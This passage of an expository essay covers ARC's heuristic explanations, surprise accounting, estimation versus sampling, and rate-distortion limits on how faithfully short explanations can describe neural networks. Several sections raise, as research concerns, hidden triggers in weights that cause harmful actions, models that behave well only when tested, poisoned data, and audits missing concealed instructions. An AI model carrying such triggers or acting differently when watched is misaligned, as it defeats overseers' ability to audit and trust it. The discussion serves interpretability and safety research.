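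For the same amount of computation, the method is more accurate than sampling, and its advantage grows with the width. Multiplying the tables in step 2 takes about as much computation as running the network on a small multiple of *n* inputs. Sampling that many inputs gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/n, while the calculation gives one proportional to 1/n². Wu and colleagues prove more generally that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best algorithm needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor proportional to *n*. The proof covers networks whose nonlinear functions are polynomials, but the experiments mostly used the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

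### Where the calculation wins

The researchers checked their estimates against the average of about 17 billion samples per network. They tried widths from 4 to 256, depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers, and values of *K* from 1 to 4. At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm compared with sampling as follows:

| Hidden layers | Mean squared error at equal cost |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller than sampling's |
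| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger than sampling's once *K* reaches 4 |

The error grows with depth, roughly in proportion to the number of layers raised to the power *K*, whereas sampling error doesn't depend on depth. The algorithms also do badly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on steps that account for few of them.

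ARC has since opened a contest to improve on these algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. In the version that the blogger jamesrahenry describes, the networks have 32 layers of 256 neurons, much deeper than those in the paper. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports similar methods for other random problems, such as estimating how many solutions a random logical formula has.

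The calculation is especially good at estimating small probabilities. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's input exceeds 3 in a network with four hidden layers. Their algorithm used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. If the true probability is 1 in 570,000, that many samples will almost always contain no such event, so the sampling estimate will be zero. The algorithm's typical error at that probability was below 30%.

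### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

The calculation drops many small terms without proving that they stay small in the particular network. ARC calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. It starts by assuming that the parts of a calculation are independent, and the estimate changes when someone points out a connection between them.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. If there is no reason to favour any digit, each should average 4.5, so the first estimate for the twenty digits is 90. The digit for √101 turns out to be 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5 because the other nineteen digits stay at 4.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which lowers it to 90 again. The actual sum is 78, so the first estimate was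 12 too high, but nobody could have predicted the direction of the error without doing some of the calculations. Christiano and colleagues propose this unpredictability as a general requirement, since anyone who can foresee that the next revision will be upwards should already have raised the estimate.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that ARC prefers such estimates to proofs because it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros, but nobody has proved it. ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation for the transformer that finds the largest number. By approximating the noise instead of bounding it, ARC got much closer to the model's true accuracy than the compact proofs had.

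A heuristic estimate can be wrong without warning. Treating the leftover noise in one of those transformers as random causes only a modest error. But if the weights contained a deliberately hidden pattern, an estimate that assumed independence could be wrong by any amount until someone found the pattern.

### Surprise accounting

ARC measures the quality of a heuristic explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

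The first term counts the arbitrary choices in the explanation, or the things in it that just happened to work out. The second measures how unlikely the observed behaviour is given the explanation. A better explanation has a lower total. The formula closely resembles the minimum description length score.

ARC works through an example with a small logic circuit. It has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, and one output. The inputs go into a top half and a bottom half, each a tree of seven AND and OR gates with NOT gates on some of the connections. A final OR gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it gives TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. ARC compares four explanations:

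| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each output, so 256 TRUEs amount to 256 bits of surprise. It takes 1 bit to specify that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so knowing this reduces the surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

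The third explanation compares the halves connection by connection. In the first layer of gates, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other has none, and in all later layers the halves match. Stating this takes 15 bits, one for each pair of connections. If the gates themselves are random, the pattern makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, with a correlation of −0.125. This raises the probability of TRUE only from 0.75 to 0.78125. The explanation reduces surprise by about 15 bits but takes 15 bits to state, so the total hardly improves.

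Specifying that each AND gate in the top half corresponds to an OR gate in the bottom half, and vice versa, takes seven more bits. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, this means the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. For every input, one half outputs TRUE, so the final OR is always TRUE and no surprise remains. This explanation is also a proof, but an explanation need not be one. The second explanation makes the result less surprising without proving anything.

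ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random. Specifying it takes 21 bits, one for each of the seven gates and one for each of the 14 places where a NOT gate could go. None of those bits appears in the final explanation, because the output is TRUE whatever the top half computes. An explanation of one property can therefore leave out the arbitrary contents. We would still need the 21 bits to explain what the top half gives on a particular input.

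This accounting is less useful for memorized facts. If a network correctly recalls a million random facts with 1,000 possible answers each, the unexplained surprise is about 10 million bits. Writing out the table as the explanation removes all of it but adds 10 million bits to the explanation's length, so the total stays the same. ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation when no other explanation has a lower total.

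### What an explanation may leave to calculation

In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation can be about as long as the network's weights and just as incomprehensible to humans. An algorithm uses the explanation to estimate the network's average behaviour. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that lets such an algorithm do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of compute. The algorithm must not assume that the network behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones.

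An example from ARC shows how this separates structure from arbitrary detail. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, but only the first ten affect its output. It outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten bits. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish this from 50%. The explanation includes only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. The 49% is due to chance, so the algorithm has to find it by running the circuit on all 1,024 settings. If it had time for only 512, it would run those and assume that half of the rest give 1.

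This supports part of the reply to incompressibility. We can often calculate an average without describing every detail that contributes to it, sometimes with much less computation than sampling requires. But the random-network algorithm still takes all 5.2 million bits of weights as input, so it doesn't make the network any shorter to describe. The average also doesn't predict the output for a particular input, which still varies as much as before.

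### Trained networks and rare triggers

The calculation ignores high-order cumulants, which works for a wide random network because they are small. ARC expected the method to fail after training, even for a network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights had been trained, because training could make the high-order cumulants the largest ones.

Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of the problem when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that their estimates may have become less reliable as the weights stopped being random. Future work could split trained weights into a structured part and a random part, and apply the calculation only to the random part.

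In the discussion under Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC acknowledged that it couldn't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. ARC said it wants to capture all the structure that a network has learned. For the exponentially large amount of unstructured detail in the network's behaviour, it wants algorithms that become more accurate the more computation they use.

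That may not be enough for rare events that depend on exact values. The event in the experiment above, a neuron's input exceeding 3, lies in the tail of a smooth distribution, so the distribution's general shape is a good guide to its probability. But if a memorized phrase that triggers a harmful action is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, it changes the averages and covariances by an immeasurably small amount. An estimator could allow for it only if the explanation included it. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record each piece of structure as it forms. Winer considers this necessary because cryptographers believe that a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can recover how it works.

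### Facts that no structure explains

A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama". This is correct because of American history, and nothing in the model's weights could explain why. Critics of ARC's plan, including a former ARC researcher, call such facts empirical regularities. An explanation has to take them as given, as a proof does with its axioms.

Critics object that nobody knows how much an explanation should be allowed to assume. If the explanation may also assume that the model behaves well whenever it is tested, it will miss a model that behaves well only in tests. Trying to explain too much causes a different problem. Suppose a model has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. A search for the simplest explanation might use up its computing budget trying to derive both facts from gravity, which the model never learned.

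One defence of the plan is that training already involves this choice. A language model memorizes Obama's name but learns a general pattern for falling fruit, without anyone telling it which facts to memorize. A well-designed measure of explanation quality might sort facts in the same way. The former researcher replied that training only has to produce good predictions. A search for explanations must also uncover deception that doesn't affect those predictions, while ignoring other details that don't affect them. This is harder, and the analogy with training doesn't explain how to do it.

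An ARC researcher first suggested working out a theory of heuristic explanations and dealing with empirical regularities later. After discussion, the researcher agreed that any realistic use of the theory in alignment would have to deal with these regularities, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. The researcher still expected the problem to become more concrete once a theory existed.

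By June 2026, Winer had a partial answer, which he presents as his own view. ARC would measure facts about the world by sampling, because no analysis of a model can show how often people ask for homework help, and would reserve its stricter method for the model. He argues that training has optimized the model's weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, while nothing has optimized the world in that way. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown average, so we can estimate the average from samples and then calculate the model's expected output from its weights. Winer makes an exception for deliberately poisoned data. Critics add that AI models now write a growing share of the text that other models process, so optimization has partly shaped the inputs too.

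Even if the division works, it doesn't shorten the description of the facts. To calculate how often a model completes people's names correctly, the estimator needs an arbitrary table of the names that occur in the world as well as the one stored in the weights. An ordinary tester could check 1,000 names and assume the model performs similarly on the rest, but under ARC's rule the estimator can't make that assumption.

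ARC has done little work on real data. Paul Christiano returned as its executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. One of those goals is to separate learning about the environment from testing the model's computation. He thinks that if the approach fails, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

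## How fidelity falls when an explanation must be short

ARC lets an explanation be as long as the network's weights. A much shorter explanation must leave out some of the arbitrary content, so it mispredicts some of the network's answers. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, gives the lowest error that a description of a given length can achieve.

### A million coin flips

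Imagine a network that has memorized the answers to *N* yes-or-no questions, where a fair coin decided each answer. An exact explanation takes *N* bits. With only *R* bits, an explanation can match at most a share *p* of the answers, where

R/N = 1 − H(p), and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) is the number of bits still missing about each answer when the explanation is right with probability *p*. It falls from 1 at p = ½ to 0 at p = 1.

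| Length of the explanation, as a share of N bits | Highest possible agreement | Agreement from listing some answers and guessing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 56% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 68% | 55% |
| 50% | 89% | 75% |
| 90% | 98.7% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The limit follows from counting. Each explanation gives one list of *N* answers, and at most 2^(N H(p)) tables match that list on a share *p* or more of the answers. There are about 2^R explanations, so at most 2^(R + N H(p)) of the 2^N possible tables have an explanation that accurate. With a million questions and explanations of 500,000 bits, fewer than one table in 2^31,000 has an explanation that matches at least 90% of its answers.

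An explanation can match more answers than a partial list of the same length. Giving only the majority answer in each group of three takes a third of a bit per answer and matches 75% of the answers on average. Listing one answer in three and guessing the others matches 67%. More elaborate codes that work on longer blocks can get close to 83%, the limit for this length.

Fidelity falls gradually as the explanation gets shorter. Rao proves that, for any function, allowing a longer explanation never raises the lowest achievable error. For coin flips, the first tenth of the bits adds 18 percentage points of agreement and the last tenth adds 1.3. Agreement has a ceiling below 100% only if we limit the explanation to less than the length of the full table.

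### Facts with many possible answers

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, apply the same theory to facts with more than two possible answers. If each fact has *V* equally likely answers and the explanation gets a share *e* of them wrong, then

R/N ≥ log₂ V − H(e) − e log₂(V − 1).

Wang and colleagues study how many facts a language model forgets when its memory is too small. Their proof depends only on the number of bits in the memory, so the same limit applies to an explanation that must reproduce a network's answers. With 1,000 possible answers, an explanation with half the bits needed to list every answer can match at most 60% of them, and one with a tenth of the bits can match at most 16%. Listing as many answers as fit matches 50% and 10%, so clever coding helps much less here than with coin flips.

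These figures assume that the reader already has the questions. An explanation that must also specify which facts the network has memorized needs more bits. But one fact can answer several questions. For example, a person's date of birth also gives their age and star sign. If each fact answers five questions, the same explanation covers five times as many questions.

Interference has a similar curve. For independent numbers drawn from a bell curve, each additional bit per number halves the smallest achievable typical error. Ten thousand random feature directions in a 500-dimensional layer have 5 million coordinates. Using 3 bits for each, or 15 million bits in total, can at best reduce the typical error in a coordinate to an eighth. An explanation that omits the coordinates leaves out all the interference, which reduces fidelity only slightly if the interference is weak.

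### When only some answers are arbitrary

Real networks also learn rules, and rules can be short. Suppose that a share *s* of the queries to a network needs an arbitrary fact, and that a short set of rules gives all the other answers. An explanation's highest possible agreement is then

(1 − s) + s × (the highest possible agreement on the facts).

For facts with 1,000 possible answers, this gives:

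| Share of queries that need a fact | Rules alone | Rules and a tenth of the bits for the facts | Rules and half of the bits for the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 90% | 92% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 58% | 80% |

The share of queries that need a fact can be very different from the facts' share of the description. If the rules take 100,000 bits and a million facts take 10 million bits, the rules are only about 1% of the full description. But if 1% of the queries need a fact, the rules alone reproduce 99% of the answers. So we can't infer the ceiling on a short explanation's fidelity from measurements of how many random facts a network can store, even if we know the network is full.

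*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides what a network learns from its training data into three parts: the rules, the facts that the rules don't determine, and a record of which examples were in the training set. All three share the network's limited capacity. The third part doesn't help with the task, but it can affect the network's answers, so an exact explanation has to include it. Xu and colleagues also prove that learning the rules accurately isn't enough for a network to distinguish true facts from false ones. An explanation that contains only the rules isn't enough to distinguish them either.

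One remedy is to score an explanation separately on the examples that follow a rule and on the memorized facts. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) measures error this way, on training data in which some labels follow a rule and the rest are random. Separate scores would show whether an explanation with 99% fidelity overall reproduces any of the facts.

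### The ceiling depends on the measure

If we have 500,000 bits to describe a million coin flips, we can record half the flips exactly and guess the rest, which gets 75% of them right. We can instead use a code that spreads the errors over all the flips, which gets 89% right.

Average loss gives a different result. Here the explanation assigns a probability to each answer, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the network's actual answer. An explanation of *R* bits can reduce the total loss by at most *R* bits, so the average loss is at least 1 − R/N. Both explanations reach this minimum:

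| Explanation | Agreement | Average loss per answer | Answers the reader can be sure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that spreads the errors | 89% | 0.5 bits | None |
| List of half the answers | 75% | 0.5 bits | 500,000 |

The code is better for predicting the network's next answer, while the list is more useful to someone who has to know when to trust the explanation.

Worst-case error is stricter than either measure. If an explanation fails when it gets any answer wrong, then for nearly all tables, every explanation shorter than the full table fails. This curve does have a step, at 100% of the length. Rao notes that the average error can never exceed the worst-case error, so a guarantee about the worst case also covers the average, but not vice versa.

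Agreement can also be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If a network accepts one claim in a million as true, the explanation "it rejects everything" agrees with it 99.9999% of the time. We need to ask what share α of the accepted claims the explanation identifies, and what share β of the other claims it wrongly includes. Xu and colleagues prove that when the accepted claims are random and very rare, an explanation (in their case, a network's memory) with *R* bits for each accepted claim must have

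β ≥ 2^(−(R + H(α))/α).

For α = 1, Guo and Li proved this limit for recognizing random strings. At 7 bits per claim, an explanation with α = 1 must wrongly include at least about 7,800 claims for every claim the network accepts. If the explanation may miss half of the accepted claims, the minimum falls to about 15. Both explanations use the same number of bits, so the choice between them depends on whether misses or false alarms do more harm.

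Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this dependence on purpose a general principle. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. They observe that an explanation at the highest precision would include a lot of noise.

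### A high average can hide nearly all the facts

The calculations so far have assumed that every fact comes up equally often, but in real text a few facts come up constantly and most hardly ever do. Consider a million facts with 1,000 possible answers each, where the second most common fact comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Listing the 1,000 most common facts covers 52% of queries. Listing the 100,000 most common covers 84%, using a tenth of the bits needed to list them all. When all the facts were equally common, a tenth of the bits was enough for only 16%.

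If one query in ten needs a fact and the explanation also includes the rules, it agrees with the network on 98.4% of queries overall. But it omits 900,000 of the million facts, and guesses about those would be wrong 99.9% of the time. Tests on ordinary text would hardly reveal this, because only 1.6% of ordinary queries involve the omitted facts.

A score of 98.4% may be more than enough for a question about typical behaviour. But a safety investigator may care most about the rare entries, and for those this explanation is no better than none. The score also depends on how the test is weighted. The same explanation scores 10% on a test that covers each of the million facts once.

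### Theorems against complete explanation

The strongest general claim about explanation comes from Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. They prove that four conditions can't all hold: the task is complex, the AI performs well, the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. By completely faithful they mean that a fixed program can calculate the AI's output probabilities from the explanation to any precision. Apart from small terms, their inequality says

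average loss + length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct output, given the input.

The proof turns an explanation into a way of compressing outputs. For an input *x* with correct output *y*, a faithful explanation gives the probability that the AI assigns to each output, and a standard code uses these probabilities to encode *y* in about −log₂ of its probability, in bits. The explanation and the encoded *y* are together enough to print *y* from *x*, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that does this.

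Suzuki and Wang conclude that we should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use. They also want AI governance to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. This is sensible advice, but the theorem supports it less than it seems to, because the inequality concerns the complexity of one output at a time. An output's complexity is never much greater than its length, since a program can contain the output. For a fact with 1,000 possible answers, the theorem requires at most about 10 bits of explanation, whereas the counting argument requires 10 million bits for a table of a million such facts. So if the outputs are short enough for a person to read, the theorem doesn't prove that a faithful explanation must be too long to read.

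The theorem also imposes no constraint when the outputs are complex only because they are random. Suzuki and Wang point out that dice rolls are hard to compress, but the AI's average loss already accounts for all of that difficulty. To show that their inequality can require more, they use a task with one fixed output, a long, memorized random string with no short description.

Suzuki and Wang also construct tasks whose exact description can be as long as we like, but where an AI with a very short explanation comes as close as we like to the best possible performance. They do this by moving a tiny amount of probability to an output with a very long description. Describing the task exactly requires describing that output, but ignoring it barely reduces performance. They leave the study of partly faithful explanations to future work.

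Rao's other theorems show a similar gap between exact and approximate explanation. One shows that explanations of functions whose output changes gradually with their inputs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If we divide the range of each input into ten parts and state one output for each combination, two inputs require 100 entries and twenty require 10²⁰. But this growth applies to the hardest such functions. A trained network with a billion 16-bit parameters can be described exactly in about 16 billion bits, however many inputs it has.

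Rao also argues that no regulation can both allow unlimited AI capabilities and require human-readable explanations with negligible error. Whether this holds depends on what counts as negligible. When 1% of queries need arbitrary facts, a short list of rules gets that 1% wrong, however many facts the network has stored.

These theorems limit what anyone can demand of every possible function. We can't use them to find the curve for a particular trained network, and no algorithm can calculate it in general. When researchers generated the training data at random, we know the curve for the stored answers but not for other inputs. For ordinary language models, we can only measure how well particular explanations do. Turner, Wu and Batson did this by deleting virtual weights from their one-layer model and recording how much the loss rose. Their results show that at least that much fidelity is possible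 at each length, but another kind of explanation could achieve more.

### The case for optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture instead that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system, as long as the knowledge behind it is not too complex. This conjecture is called the weak principle of explanatory optimism. Gauderis and colleagues remark that interpretability researchers usually rely on it without stating it.

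The conjecture and the impossibility theorems can both be true, because Suzuki and Wang rule out explanations that are both short and perfect, while the conjecture is about most of the important behaviour. In the example where rules reproduce 99% of the answers, a person could understand nearly all of the network's behaviour even though an exact description takes 10 million bits. The conjecture also doesn't require the explanation to be short. A list of a million entries such as "LeBron James plays for the Lakers" is long, but anyone can understand each entry.

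In most cases, whether the conjecture holds depends on what counts as important. If important means common, the evidence that networks learn general rules supports the conjecture, but if a single hidden instruction can be important, the conjecture may be false for a network whose other behaviour is easy to explain. The limit on complexity is also unspecified, so a defender can answer almost any failure by saying the behaviour was too complex to count.

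Gauderis and colleagues use the conjecture to explain why compressing a network might make it easier to understand. They treat explanation as a rate-distortion problem, but they fix the fidelity instead of the length. The user chooses how much error to tolerate and on which inputs, then looks for the simplest explanation within that tolerance. They choose a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures they expect people to understand, such as sparse ones. If the code ranks structures by how easily people actually understand them, every reduction in length guarantees a simpler explanation overall.

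The theorems don't depend on the conjecture being true. If it is false for a network, the search for a shorter version will fail. But the guarantee requires a code that ranks structures correctly, and finding one may be as hard as the original problem. Without such a code, a shorter description could be harder to read.

They also cite a theorem that deep networks can efficiently approximate any function that breaks down into a manageable number of small parts, which includes everything a computer can calculate efficiently. A table of a million facts also breaks down into small parts, each of which checks a little of the question or supplies a little of the answer. But it takes about as many parts as there are facts, so an explanation made entirely of simple parts can still be as long as the table.

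### How long is too long?

Suzuki and Wang argue that explanations must be short because people can read and remember only so much. At 238 words a minute and 4.6 characters a word, someone who read day and night would get through about 4 billion bits of text a year. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 16 billion bits of weights, which would take about four years to read. People can memorize even less than they can read, and the record for reciting the digits of π is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

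Nobody would learn much from reading the weights, so a list of facts in plain words is a fairer test. A 7-billion-parameter model might hold 35 million to 1.4 billion facts of 10 bits each. At five words per fact, reading the list nonstop would take 17 months to 56 years, so it isn't a practical explanation for one reader.

Few people read all of a long reference work. Suzuki and Wang argue that a long explanation is readable only if it is regular, in which case a short version exists. A telephone directory is a counterexample, because it is irregular but people need only one entry at a time. Software can find a name in a sorted list of a billion entries in about 30 steps. For questions about a single input, it is therefore better to limit the time needed to find the relevant entry than the length of the whole explanation.

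Auditing everything the network knows is harder, because the auditor may not know which entry to look for. Software could check all 1.4 billion facts against a general description of what would be dangerous, and a person could read the entries it flags. The software's accuracy can then matter more than the number of facts. If it wrongly flags one harmless entry in a million, the person has to read 1,400 false alarms, which takes about half an hour. If it wrongly flags one in a thousand, the false alarms take about 490 hours.

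The list must also be in a form that the software can search. By Suzuki and Wang's definition, the weights and the code that runs them are already a completely faithful explanation, and a computer can read all of it in seconds or minutes. But an auditor can't search the weights for every instruction to send out passwords, because nobody knows what such an instruction would look like there. A list in plain words could be longer than the weights and still be much more useful. However, someone first has to extract the list from the network, and searching it can't reveal entries that the extraction missed.
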